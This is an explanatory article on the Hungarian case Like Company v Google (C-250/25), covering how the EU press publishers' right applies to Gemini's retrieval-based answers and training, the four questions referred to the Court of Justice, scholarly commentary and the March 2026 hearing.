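# Like Company v Google: the Hungarian lawsuit over Gemini's use of press articles (Case C-250/25)

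## The press publishers' right and how Gemini answers questions about the news

*Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Case C-250/25) is a lawsuit over an AI chatbot's use of news articles. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google before the Budapest Környéki Törvényszék, the regional court for the area around Budapest. It complains about answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, at first named Bard, gave between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024, including a summary of an article about a singer's wish to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The company also alleges that Google trained the software behind Gemini on its articles. The regional court suspended the proceedings and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union four questions about EU law. The case is the first about generative AI to reach that Court, according to the Court's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado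 General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court, delivered his advice on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) recommends that the judges set the training questions aside as hypothetical and concentrate on the chatbot's answers. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, sets out the two situations in which a chatbot's use of a press article would infringe the publisher's rights under this advice. Either the chatbot обtained the article by circumventing measures that restrict automated copying, or its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that a reader can do without the original. "Form of expression" means the way an article tells its story, as opposed to the facts it reports, which anyone may repeat. The judges have not yet ruled.

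### Who decides what

The Budapest court has asked the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling. A national court that has to apply EU law may ask the Court of Justice what that law means, or whether an EU act is valid, before it gives judgment. The Court of Justice answers those questions but does not decide the dispute, so the Budapest court must determine whether Google infringed Like Company's rights. It must follow the Court of Justice's answer, which also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. A ruling on chatbots would therefore affect cases well beyond Hungary.

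An Advocate General is a member of the Court who independently proposes a legal solution to a case but takes no part in the judges' decision. The proposal binds neither the judges nor the national court, though it can be a fair guide to the ruling. In May 2026 the Court's Grand Chamber, its larger formation for important cases, decided a dispute between Meta and the Italian communications regulator over the same press publishers' right that Like Company invokes. Rosati (2026), in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*, found that the Court had substantially endorsed an earlier Opinion by Advocate General Szpunar. This is only one example, and the dispute did not concern chatbots.

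Szpunar also gives some parts of the new Opinion less weight than others. At point 3 he says he will discuss the hypothetical matters to assist the Court, but will sometimes offer "a provisional view only" on them, which he may refine in later cases. His remarks on training are therefore weaker guidance than his remarks on Gemini's answers, even before the Court rules.

### A right for publishers

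The right at the centre of the lawsuit comes from Article 15 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the CDSM Directive, short for "Copyright in the Digital Single Market". A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own national law.

The preamble explains that once newspapers went online, news aggregators and media monitoring services built businesses on reusing their articles. Publishers struggled to license that reuse, partly because EU law did not recognise publishers themselves as rightholders. They often relied on rights that journalists had transferred to them by contract, which made licensing and enforcement slow and complicated. Legislators had Google most directly in mind. Verfassungsblog (2025) traces the new right to the links and short extracts that appeared in Google News and Google Search.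 In his July 2025 Opinion in the Meta case, quoted in The Star's *EU's top court adviser sides with Italy in Meta Platforms dispute* (2025), Szpunar said the right is meant to set the conditions on which platforms actually use press publications and to let publishers have a fair share of the revenue from that use.

Article 15(1) lets publishers of press publications authorise or forbid "information society service providers" to reproduce those publications online or make them available to the public online. The phrase is the EU's term for providers of services supplied over the internet at a user's request, normally for payment.

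The Directive defines a press publication as a collection made up mainly of journalistic writing, though it can include photographs and video. It must be an item within a periodical or regularly updated publication under a single title, it must aim to inform the general public, and a service provider must have editorial responsibility for it. Daily papers, magazines and news websites qualify, but scientific journals and blogs that run without a publisher's editorial control do not. The publisher must also be established in a member state, with its registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the Union, so an American newspaper with no European base has no claim under Article 15.

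The press publishers' right lasts two years, counted from 1 January of the year after publication. The article about the dolphins, published in July 2023, was therefore protected until the end of 2025. Its protection had lapsed when Szpunar gave his Opinion, but it was in force throughout the period Like Company complains about. Article 15 does not apply to anything first published before 6 June 2019.

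The publisher has a right to refuse, which is stronger than a right to be paid. This distinction was central to the Meta case, in which Meta argued that Italy had gone beyond the Directive by empowering its regulator to set "fair compensation" for publishers when negotiations with a platform failed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026), a press release on the ruling, gives the conditions such a scheme must meet. The payment must be in return for permission, publishers must remain able to refuse that permission or grant it free of charge, and a provider that does not use press publications owes nothing. In the passage that Rosati quotes, the Court rules out replacing the exclusive right with "a mere right to compensation". If Gemini's handling of an article falls within the right, Google therefore needed permission beforehand and cannot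 make up for its absence by offering to pay later. If the handling is not a protected use, Google owes nothing under Article 15.

### How it differs from the journalist's copyright

Like Company is relying on the press publishers' right and confirmed at the hearing that it is not claiming copyright, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reported the Opinion as a warning about copyright rules, which is reasonable shorthand because the press publishers' right is legally a right related to copyright.

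Copyright and the press publisher's right can both protect the same article. Copyright begins with the person who wrote the article. It protects the text as that person's own intellectual creation, and in the EU it lasts for seventy years after the author's death. The publisher's right is based on the organisational and financial effort of producing the publication. It lasts for a much shorter time and covers only online use by online services.

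Article 15(2) gives authors' rights priority over the press publishers' right if the two conflict. A publisher cannot use its right against the journalists whose work it printed, or stop them from exploiting that work elsewhere. If a freelance reporter licenses a piece non-exclusively to two newspapers, the first paper cannot invoke Article 15 to keep it off the second paper's website. Authors are also entitled to an appropriate share of the revenue publishers receive from online services for the use of press publications.

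### What stays free

The right under Article 15 does not cover private and non-commercial uses by individual users, such as sharing an article with friends, although ordinary copyright still applies to them. It also does not cover hyperlinks or "individual words or very short extracts". The Directive does not specify a length for "very short". According to its preamble, short extracts are excluded because a few words do not necessarily undermine a publisher's investment, but the exclusion should not be read so broadly that the right loses its effect, given how massively online services aggregate the press. Courts therefore have to decide how many sentences a chatbot may copy.

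The right also does not cover facts. This exclusion appears in recital 57 of the preamble, not in Article 15 itself, but it matters more to this lawsuit than any of the others because most questions people ask chatbots about current events are requests for facts. A newsroom that learns from a competitor's website that a town plans an aquarium may report the plan in its own words without permission. According to the Court of Justice's summary of the Opinion, the right protects the investment behind a publication and gives the publisher no monopoly over the news itself.

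Two further limits come from general copyright law. The usual exceptions apply, including the one for quotation in criticism or review, which requires fair practice and, where possible, a mention of the source. The right also does not cover independent creation, and two accounts of the same event will resemble each other anyway. The IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* observed in May 2025 that a claimant has to prove derivation, meaning that the disputed text came from its own.

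### Reproduction and making available

Article 15 defines the publisher's two powers by reference to an older law, the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), or InfoSoc Directive.

Article 2 defines reproduction very broadly. It covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent" copying of all or part of a work, by any means and in any form. This includes a copy held in a server's memory for a fraction of a second as well as a printout. Taken alone, the definition would make ordinary browsing a legal problem, because a computer has to copy a web page before displaying it.

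Article 5(1) exempts certain temporary copies. The copy must be transient or incidental, form an integral and essential part of a technological process, and have no economic significance of its own. Its sole purpose must be either to let an intermediary transmit material between third parties in a network or to enable a lawful use of the material. Google relies on this exemption, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. The condition about economic significance is awkward for a commercial chatbot, since the copies it makes in the background contribute to a product.

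Under Article 3(2), someone makes protected material available to the public by offering it so that people can access it from a place and at a time they choose. Posting an article on an open website is a clear example. A television broadcast at a fixed hour does not qualify, because viewers do not choose when it airs. Authors have a broader right over any communication of their works to the public, including broadcasts, but press publishers have only the narrower right.

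The rights of reproduction and making available to the public cover different conduct. A copy on a server that nobody outside the company can see may be a reproduction, but it is not made available to the public. A chatbot's answer on a user's screen may raise issues under both rights.

### The text and data mining exception

The main exception at issue in the case is Article 4 of the CDSM Directive, which permits copying for text and data mining. The Directive defines this as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends or correlations. Both companies and universities may rely on the exception, and Szpunar would generally apply it to training language models.

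Anyone relying on the text and data mining exception must have lawful access to the material. Under the preamble, this includes material that the rightholder has put online for the public. They may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. The exception must also pass the three-step test from the InfoSoc Directive: it applies only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests.

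The general mining exception does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". For material on the open web, only machine-readable means are appropriate under the preamble, and these include metadata and a website's terms and conditions. Many publishers use a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that automated programs should not access. Publishers cannot opt out of a separate exception in Article 3, which lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine for scientific purposes. The Directive also makes contract terms that contradict the research exception unenforceable, but it does not do the same for the general exception, so a publisher can prohibit commercial mining by contract.

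The IPKat points out that Article 4 covers reproduction and extraction (taking contents from a database) but does not mention making available to the public. Even if Article 4 is read broadly, a chatbot provider whose answers made articles available to the public would need another defence for that.

### One question, from prompt to answer

Gemini runs on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to understand and generate language. An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from all the text before it. Its predictions depend on the patterns it learned in training and the text it is given as input. A model whose training ended in spring has learned no patterns from that summer's news, so it can answer questions about the summer's news only if someone supplies that news as input.

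Gemini answers questions about the news using retrieval, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and Google calls grounding. Google explains it with an example question about football in its documentation for developers who build applications on Gemini, though the consumer chatbot may differ in its details.

When a user asks Gemini who won Euro 2024, the model first determines whether a web search would improve its answer. Here it would, so the model writes its own search query, "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", and runs it. One prompt can trigger several searches, such as one for the winner and another for the score of the final. The system gathers text from the relevant pages the search engine returns and adds it to the model's input alongside the user's question. The model then predicts its answer from both. In Google's example, it writes that Spain beat England 2-1, with a link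 to Al Jazeera, and that this was Spain's record fourth title, with a link to UEFA's site.

Google's documentation describes the gathering and inserting of text in a single line, saying that the model "processes the search results". This step matters to the lawsuit because text from a publisher's page cannot enter the model's input unless the system copies it, at least briefly. That copy, which the user never sees, is a technical reproduction. The model then writes its answer, which may or may not resemble the article. When the query is about current affairs, the pages are usually press articles, according to the Court of Justice's press release.

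Publishers object at both places, for reasons Szpunar sets out at point 2 of the Opinion. They complain that services like Gemini take articles from their websites without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles, which costs publishers revenue and could eventually threaten their survival. The football example shows why the second grievance is hard to turn into a legal claim. The reader has no reason to open either of the linked pages, so the sites lose a visit. But the answer consists of a winner, a score and a tally of titles, and anyone may use facts of that kind. A request to summarise a particular article carries more legal risk, because the answer can pick up more of the article's wording and structure.

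Like Company's example is such a request, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) identified the underlying process as retrieval. The post adds that chatbots that summarise websites on demand may seem novel, but the overall process is not. Google's account of its system supports this. According to Inside Privacy's summary, Google told the Budapest court that the chatbot has no database from which to pull content for users and relies on Google Search.

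### Training comes earlier

Training is over before the user asks anything. Developers assemble a large collection of text, which involves copying it, and have the network repeatedly predict the next word. After each prediction, an algorithm compares the result with the real text and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make similar predictions slightly better. By the end of training, the weights hold patterns drawn from the whole collection. When the model answers a question without searching, it works from those patterns.

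Answers that Gemini generates without search can be out of date. An older version of Google's documentation includes an example from October 2024, when the model was asked who had won the Super Bowl that year. It named the Kansas City Chiefs but gave the year as 2023. The Chiefs won in both years, so the team was correct, but the answer referred to the previous year's game.

A retrieved article, by contrast, enters the model's input for a single query and shapes only that answer, without changing the model's weights. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars that submitted a comment on the case, makes the same distinction and notes that data used in retrieval does not generally form part of the learning process. An article published in the morning can therefore appear in an answer that afternoon without any model having trained on it. A model may also have trained on an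 article that never leaves a trace in its answers.

For a publisher, this is partly a problem of proof. If a chatbot that can search the web summarises a recent article accurately, the summary is good evidence that the chatbot retrieved the article but very little evidence that anyone trained a model on it.

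## Like Company's lawsuit against Google

Like Company Kft., a Hungarian limited liability company, publishes local news online. Its portals include balatonkornyeke.hu, which covers the area around Lake Balaton, and budapestkornyeke.hu, which covers the area around Budapest.

Balatonkornyeke.hu is free to read. The company earns its money from advertisements on its pages, in proportion to the number of visitors, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). Pálmai's *BudaPestkörnyéke.hu népszavazási/választási bannerzóna árjegyzéke*, a notice to Hungary's State Audit Office, lists prices for political advertising on the Budapest portal. A thousand views of a banner near the top of the page cost 400 forints, or roughly one euro, and banners elsewhere cost between 150 and 350 forints. At those rates, the portal loses less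 than half a forint per banner when a reader stays with the chatbot, so the loss becomes serious only when many readers do.

The defendant is Google Ireland Limited, an Irish company in the Alphabet group. Like Company sued it rather than the American parent because Google Ireland provides Gemini and Google Search to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

### The dolphin article

On 21 July 2023 balatonkornyeke.hu published an article about Kozsó, a well-known Hungarian singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Kozsó said he had dreamed of this for more than twenty years. Kluwer Copyright Blog found what is very probably the article, with a headline about the popular singer not giving up. It also referred to other pieces on Like Company's portals, about Kozsó's stay in hospital, his interests, a prison sentence he had served in the United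 States and a fine for stealing electricity. An answer about the singer could therefore draw on Like Company's reporting without using the dolphin article.

Later, an unknown user asked the chatbot for a summary, in Hungarian, of the balatonkornyeke.hu article about Kozsó's plan to introduce dolphins into the lake. Kluwer Copyright Blog pointed out that the user evidently knew of the article already, because the prompt identified both the website and the story. The user may have read the article before asking, so the prompt alone does not prove that the portal lost a visit. The user did not paste in any of the article's text and got the plan slightly wrong, since the singer was planning an aquarium beside the lake. The chatbot replied with a detailed summary, much of it invented.

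At the hearing in Luxembourg on 10 March 2026, Like Company's lawyer, Gyula Rátz, called this exchange one illustration of a broader problem, according to Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews*. The lawsuit concerns what Rátz described as continuous use of the company's publications. The Budapest court also sees the dispute as larger than one answer. It observed that different answers may show different parts of the same article, and that a user could combine them into something more extensive.

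### What the Budapest court has to decide

Like Company has asked the Budapest court to find that Google infringed its rights by reproducing its press publications electronically and by making their content available to the public. Like Company also complains about training in its arguments, but does not include it in this request.

CMS's *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2025), an entry in the law firm's tracker of AI cases, lists only one remedy, a finding of infringement. Like Company has not asked the court for a specific sum. A finding in its favour could still strengthen its position in a later claim for money or in licence negotiations. The filing date of the lawsuit is not public.

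The reference cites Paragraphs 82/A, 82/C and 94(1) of Hungary's copyright law, Law LXXVI of 1999. Hungary added the press publishers' right to this law when it implemented the CDSM Directive in 2021. Under Paragraph 94(1), which concerns civil claims, a rightholder can ask the court to declare that an infringement has taken place, and can demand that the infringer stop or hand over what it gained. The Budapest court considers the Hungarian rules essentially identical to the EU ones, so the Court of Justice's interpretation of the Directive would largely settle how to interpret Hungarian law too.

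Two further provisions on electronic commerce, Paragraphs 2 and 7(3) of Law CVIII of 2001, concern search services and the principle that an intermediary has no duty to monitor the information it handles. Google relies on that principle in its defence.

Like Company invokes only the press publishers' right, but it sometimes uses the language of copyright in its pleadings. When it complains about training, for instance, it says that the chatbot used works by Hungarian authors.

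### Two versions of the claim period

The period covered by Like Company's claim starts on 13 June 2023 in every account of the case. It ends on 7 February 2024 in the summary of the Budapest court's March 2025 reference, but on 31 May 2024 in the Opinion and the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release.

The shorter period ends on the day it does because Google renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini the next day, 8 February 2024. The longer period adds almost four months of the service under its new name. The renaming makes no legal difference, since Google Ireland provided the chatbot before and after it, but the longer period gives Like Company more of the chatbot's answers to rely on.

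The start date is harder to explain. Google opened Bard to users in the European Union, including Hungary, on 13 July 2023, exactly one month after the claim begins. It is difficult to see how the chatbot's answers to Hungarian users could have infringed Like Company's rights before then. Someone may have written June for July. Kluwer Copyright Blog pointed out that the claim also begins before the dolphin article appeared, and suggested that one of the dates was wrong. That is less of a problem for Like Company, because the claim extends to its other articles. The claim covers the dolphin answer only if the user asked the question between 21 July 2023 and 31 May 2024.

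The two-year term of the press publishers' right narrows the claim further. Protection for articles published in 2020 expired at the end of 2022, before the claim period began. Protection for articles from 2021 expired at the end of 2023, partway through the period. Like Company could have held the right until 31 May 2024 only for articles published in 2022 or later. It would need to identify the articles behind its allegation of continuous use, and their dates, for a court to determine how many count.

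At the hearing, Like Company also named Google Search and two of its AI features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union heard Like Company's submissions* (2026). AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results, and AI Mode lets users hold a conversation with the search engine. Google brought AI Overviews to the first EU countries in March 2025 and began testing AI Mode in the United States the same month. Neither feature can have infringed Like Company's rights in Hungary during the claim period, but a ruling on Gemini's answers could well affect both.

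### Like Company's arguments

Like Company argues that the chatbot's answer shows the chatbot "knew" what was in the protected article, meaning that it had access to the text. In the company's view, Google reproduced the article and made it available to the public by giving that answer, and it makes no difference that the text appeared in a chat window rather than on a page of search results.

Like Company also argues that Google used more than the individual words or very short extracts that the press publishers' right does not cover. In its view, an online service should be allowed to take only the title of an article without permission. It also objects to defining a "very short" extract as a share of the whole article. If a service could freely use a tenth of any article, it could take 20 words from a 200-word item but 300 words from a 3,000-word investigation. Publishers would then have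 the least protection for their longest texts, where Like Company says the economic harm could be significant.

Like Company supports this narrow reading by appealing to the purpose of Article 15. It argues that any free display beyond a mere reference harms publishers, and that the provision would be pointless if services could show such content without paying. This reading is stricter than the Directive's text, which allows free use of very short extracts whether or not they come from the title.

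Like Company agreed to let search engines display its content, but it says this consent covered only the display that the law permits, not a chatbot's answers. It also argues that there was no consent at all because Google paid nothing. Lack of payment alone does not rule out consent, because a publisher may grant permission free of charge, as the Court of Justice confirmed in the Meta case. The company's first argument is stronger, because permission for one kind of use does not extend to others.

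Like Company also alleges that Google infringed its right of reproduction by training the chatbot. It says the amount and relevance of the data Google fed into the system went beyond the exception. At the hearing, it argued that the place of training should not matter under EU law, because technology companies could otherwise avoid European rules by moving their servers abroad.

Rátz presented the case as being about much more than a local portal's advertising income. "Today, we are deciding the future of quality journalism," he told the judges, according to Courthouse News. He said the case would determine whether publishers keep any real bargaining power against companies that use journalism at scale, and whether their rights have practical force when an AI service answers readers directly. He also spoke of fair compensation. He described a loss of readers across the whole press, but a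 single summary of an article about dolphins is only limited evidence of that.

### Google's defence

Google asked the Budapest court to dismiss the claim. It argued first that Hungarian law does not apply, because it trained the chatbot outside Hungary and used no Hungarian hardware. *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) reports a more precise version of this argument from the hearing. Google accepted that the applicable law is that of the country where a claimant seeks protection, which is Hungary. It maintained that Hungarian law could govern the chatbot's answers but not training in another country.

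Szpunar tested this position by suggesting that a court might have to look at the whole chain of actions leading to an alleged infringement, and he cited an earlier ruling on designs, *Acacia*. Google's counsel objected that copyright consists of separate rights and that a court should analyse each act on its own, as with printing a book and distributing the copies. Guadamuz, who teaches at the University of Sussex, sided with Google because treating training and answering as one act could lead courts to treat the patterns in a model as copies of the articles it was trained on. Looking at the whole chain would help Like Company because a Hungarian court could then take account of training that happened abroad.

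Google denies that Gemini's answers reproduce the article or make it available to the public. It relies on the concept of a "new public", which the Court of Justice has developed in cases about matters such as hyperlinks. A publisher that puts an article on an open website addresses every internet user, so someone who links to the article reaches no new public and does not communicate it again. Google applies the same reasoning to Gemini, whose answers are open to the same internet users who could have visited balatonkornyeke.hu. This argument can help Google only against the allegation of making available, since a copy can infringe the right of reproduction without reaching any public.

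Google also argues that its answers stay within the freedom to use individual words or very short extracts. If the court finds a protected use, Google relies on the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining.

Google's defence against the charge of copying relies partly on the chatbot's errors. Google says the chatbot's answer was not identical to any of Like Company's articles and repeated only some of the facts in them. It says most of the rest came from no article and was the product of "hallucination", the usual term for false statements that a language model generates as if they were true. Google described generative AI to the court as an experimental technology that can misinterpret information or make things up.

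Google also told the court that Gemini is a creative tool that helps users find ideas and simple explanations and work more productively. It acknowledged that the chatbot can display a modified version of an article, but only if the user supplied the original in the prompt. The user who asked about the dolphins supplied a website and a subject.

Albrecht Conrad, one of Google's lawyers, said at the hearing that a text produced by predicting the next word may happen to match an existing one, and that this is "something you cannot exclude" statistically. Octavia Spineanu-Matei, the judge responsible for preparing the case, asked whether Google was acknowledging a risk of memorisation, which occurs when a model retains passages from its training texts and can repeat them. Conrad accepted that Google could not rule it out completely, but said that nothing in the Hungarian proceedings showed that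 Gemini had reproduced a specific article. His explanation concerns text that a model generates from its training, and does not address articles that Gemini has just retrieved.

Finally, Google argues that Article 15 balances compensating publishers for their investment against protecting the public's freedom to speak and to receive information, which Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. Google says that if a service had to consider the publisher's investment behind every extract, it would in effect have to check the content of the web pages its search results link to. This, it argues, would conflict with the principle that providers need not carry out such checks on their own initiative. The argument fits a search engine that sends people to other websites better than it fits a chatbot that writes the answer itself.

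## The four questions the Budapest court referred

The Budapest court decided on 10 March 2025 to refer four questions to the Court of Justice, which received them on 3 April. Like Company had asked for the reference, but a party can only suggest one. A court whose judgment is open to appeal may choose to interpret EU law itself instead of referring questions.

### A reference before the evidence

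According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the request, Like Company argued that both sides would benefit from knowing the Court's interpretation while they were still defining the dispute, because they could not adapt their statements and arguments to it later. In Hungarian civil trials, the parties first fix their claims, factual statements and offers of evidence in a preparatory phase. Once the court closes that phase, they can change their case only in limited circumstances. A publisher that learned too late that retrieval mattered and training did not might be unable to reframe its claim.

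The Budapest court referred the questions because it had never ruled on such an issue and was unsure whether the legislation Like Company relies on covers chatbots of this kind, which appeared only after the EU had adopted it. The court also wanted to know whether Article 3(2) of the InfoSoc Directive, on making available to the public, might prevent Article 15 of the CDSM Directive from applying. This concern is hard to follow, because Article 15 refers to Article 3(2) to define one of the publisher's two powers.

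The Budapest court referred the case early, before it had settled some basic facts, including whether Google had trained any model on Like Company's articles and what Google's system did between the user's prompt and the answer about dolphins. The Court of Justice advises national courts to wait until they can describe the facts and legal context in enough detail.

### Two questions about answers and two about training

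Questions 1 and 4 concern the chatbot's answers. Questions 2 and 3 concern training.

| Question | What the Budapest court asks | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose a chatbot's answer displays text partly identical to a press publisher's web page, and the text is long enough for Article 15 to protect it. Is this a communication to the public? If so, does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word from patterns? | Article 15(1) of the CDSM Directive and Article 3(2) of the InfoSoc Directive |
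| 2 | Does training an LLM-based chatbot, by observing and matching patterns, amount to reproduction? | Article 15(1) of the CDSM Directive and Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive |
| 3 | If it does, does the text and data mining exception permit such reproduction of lawfully accessible works? | Article 4 of the CDSM Directive |
| 4 | Suppose a user's instruction matches or refers to the text of a press publication, and the answer displays some or all of that publication. Does the chatbot's provider reproduce it? | Article 15(1) of the CDSM Directive and Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive |

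In question 1 the Budapest court assumes that the answer repeated some of Like Company's text, and that the repeated text was longer than the very short extracts anyone may use. Google disputes both points. In its own account of the facts, the court says only that the answer included a summary of information from Like Company's portals, and a summary can convey information without repeating any sentences from its source.

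Question 1 is also slightly misworded. The Budapest court asks about "communication to the public", the broader right that authors hold, but cites the provision that gives press publishers only the right of making available. The Court of Justice often rephrases questions to give a national court a useful answer, so the error should matter little.

The second half of question 1 reflects an argument that Google repeated at the hearing. Zoltán Szür, one of its lawyers, told the judges that the model learns linguistic patterns and constructs new text by predicting the next word, according to Courthouse News. If generating text by prediction were enough to avoid infringing the publisher's right, an LLM could repeat an entire article without infringement, because LLMs generate all their text this way.

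In question 4, the Budapest court asks whether the chatbot's provider is the one making the reproduction. It treats a prompt that contains a whole article the same as one that, as with the dolphin article, only points to the article and leaves Google's system to find the text. This difference could affect the answer.

Question 2 matters to the lawsuit only if Google used Like Company's articles for training, which the Budapest court does not establish. The court also makes the question harder than necessary by describing training as observing patterns, which does not sound like copying. In *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker concluded that training usually involves reproduction, because a system needs at least a temporary copy of an article before it can break the text into fragments and convert them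 into numbers.

Question 3 arises only if the answer to question 2 is yes. The Budapest court's phrase "lawfully accessible works" covers one condition of the text and data mining exception, but the court does not mention another, that the publisher must not have reserved its rights. The court also refers to "works", the usual term for what copyright protects, although Like Company relies only on the press publishers' right.

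The Budapest court asks about training and about the text in an answer, but none of its four questions mentions retrieval or the technical reproduction that Google's system may make during it. The court raises the text and data mining exception only for training, although Google also relies on it to defend the chatbot's answers. It does not ask about the exemption for temporary copies. Szpunar nevertheless examines the copies made during retrieval in his response to questions 1 and 4.

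### How the court described the chatbot

The Budapest court's account of the technology makes its omission of retrieval easier to understand. It wrote that Google had trained the chatbot through "the observation and matching of patterns", which it also called "string searching". In computing, string searching means finding an exact sequence of characters in a longer text, such as a name in a document. Training involves no such search, so the term makes it sound as if the chatbot was trained by looking up text.

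The Budapest court also said that Gemini is neither an information database nor an information retrieval system. It said that Gemini converts the data it collects into tokens, the small units of text that an LLM processes, rather than storing copies. But the court also said that Gemini collects data from the Google Search database and can display the content of a protected press publication when a user asks for it.

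These statements are consistent if they describe different parts of the service: the model has no library of articles to consult, but the chatbot combines the model with a search engine. The Budapest court used "chatbot" for both the model and the whole service, and listed Google Search as one of Google's generative AI chatbots.

The confusion affects which questions seem relevant. If the chatbot had no access to a database, it could have known about the singer's plan only from training or from the user, and questions 2 and 3, on training, would be important. If it used Google Search, it could have looked the article up. Kluwer Copyright Blog considered the use of search almost certain and called the connection between the training questions and the facts "spurious at best".

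The blog compared the chatbot's summary with a Google Translate version of the dolphin article. When given the page's address, Google Translate feeds the Hungarian text to an AI model and displays the English translation in a layout that imitates the original page. A chatbot summarising a web page follows much the same steps but shows the result in a chat window. The comparison helps explain the technology but does not settle whether either service needs the publisher's permission.

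Kluwer Copyright Blog wanted the distinction made clear because a court that misunderstood the technology might unnecessarily restrict what people can do with publicly available pages. Another reason was its view that the Court of Justice should decide how the text and data mining exception applies to training in a case that actually involves training.

### What scholars made of the reference

The European Copyright Society published its comment on 4 March 2026, six days before the hearing. Péter Mezei, Martin Kretschmer, Thomas Margoni, Alexander Peukert and João Pedro Quintais wrote it. They considered Like Company's complaint plausible but the reference problematic. They called the reference "factually murky" because the Budapest court had conflated a chatbot, a large language model and a search engine.

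The scholars also objected that the Budapest court had not consistently identified what the law was supposed to protect. The dispute concerns press publications under Article 15, not authors' works. They also criticised the court for mixing questions about training with questions about the use of articles in a chatbot's answers.

The European Copyright Society urged the Court of Justice to be cautious and, if it found the reference admissible, to answer questions 4 and 1 together, based on a correct understanding of next-word prediction, retrieval and the "online use" that the press publishers' right covers. The society warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of licences in which multinationals from outside Europe offer AI as a service, without resolving how creators give consent or share in the revenue. Even without the flaws in this reference, a ruling could have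 the same economic effects.

In July 2025, Hacker expected the Court to decide "the fate of advanced AI training in the EU". He concluded that the text and data mining exception covers training unless rightholders have opted out, but does not cover a chatbot's answers. In his view, an answer that displays more than a very short extract can infringe the publisher's right, and the provider is responsible for it. He thought it made no difference that the chatbot produces its answers by predicting the next word, because the test under EU law is the effect of an act. Since the exception would leave creators unpaid for training unless they had negotiated a contract, he proposed a statutory royalty or levy.

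The Budapest court's drafting also influenced Hacker's reading. He wrote that Gemini had reproduced "substantial portions of the protected content", as question 1 implies. But according to the Opinion, much of Gemini's answer had no basis in the article.

Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, was more favourable to Google. He concluded that summaries produced through retrieval fall outside Article 15(1) if they paraphrase content within the limits of very short extracts, which is compatible with Hacker's conclusion about longer passages. The two disagree about whether such a service reaches a "new public". Bonadio thought it does not, while Hacker considered the chatbot a new technical means of delivering the content, which would satisfy that requirement.

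Hoffmann's *Technological Determination of AI-Relevant Press and Copyright Law* (2025) focused on protecting journalism against scraping, the automated collection of material from websites. urheber.info's *Generative KI und der Anwendungsbereich des EU-Urheberrechts* (2025) covers work by Tim Dornis and Nicola Lucchi, who analysed both training and output. Scholars thus used the four questions to discuss several activities, only some of which were clearly connected to the answer about dolphins.

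### The hearing in Luxembourg

The Grand Chamber heard the case on 10 March 2026, exactly a year after the Budapest court decided to refer it. Fifteen judges sat under the Court's President, Koen Lenaerts. The two companies, the European Commission and several member states presented arguments, according to Hengeler Mueller (2026), a law firm representing Google.

The Commission's lawyers urged the judges to distinguish training a model from its later output. They argued that detecting patterns across large datasets is not in itself reproduction, although the legal assessment depends on how the system operates. This is compatible with Hacker's point about training, because detecting patterns may not be copying even if developers make copies beforehand.

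Szpunar asked about the whole chain of actions, from training to the answer, during a discussion of Rome II, the EU regulation that determines which country's law governs non-contractual claims. According to Guadamuz, Szpunar compared the situation to a book that someone reproduces without permission in one country and distributes in another. Google's lawyers cited *Austro-Mechana*, a case about cloud storage, as an example of the Court analysing each act separately. Szpunar replied that the analogy did not hold because *Austro-Mechana* concerned private copying.

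Guadamuz thought the comparison with a book misrepresented training. The book that crosses the border is still a copy of the work, whereas training produces a model that, in his view, contains no copies as such. He preferred a comparison with someone who reads a book in one country, then travels to another and recites or summarises it. Hacker was less certain that a model contains no copies. Models can sometimes repeat their training texts exactly, and he considered it reasonable to argue that such a model is itself a copy.

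The comparison to a travelling reader fits answers based on training better than answers based on retrieval. A chatbot that has just fetched an article is more like someone summarising it with the page open. Guadamuz himself noted that most modern answers involve retrieval and may have no connection to what the model learned in training. This supports his main argument for analysing training and answers separately.

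He also reported that Szpunar began using "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably, and took this as a sign of difficulty with the technology. Grounding and RAG both refer to retrieval, so using those two interchangeably is harmless, but treating either as training would repeat the confusion in the reference. Szpunar avoids this in the Opinion by discussing training and retrieval in separate parts.

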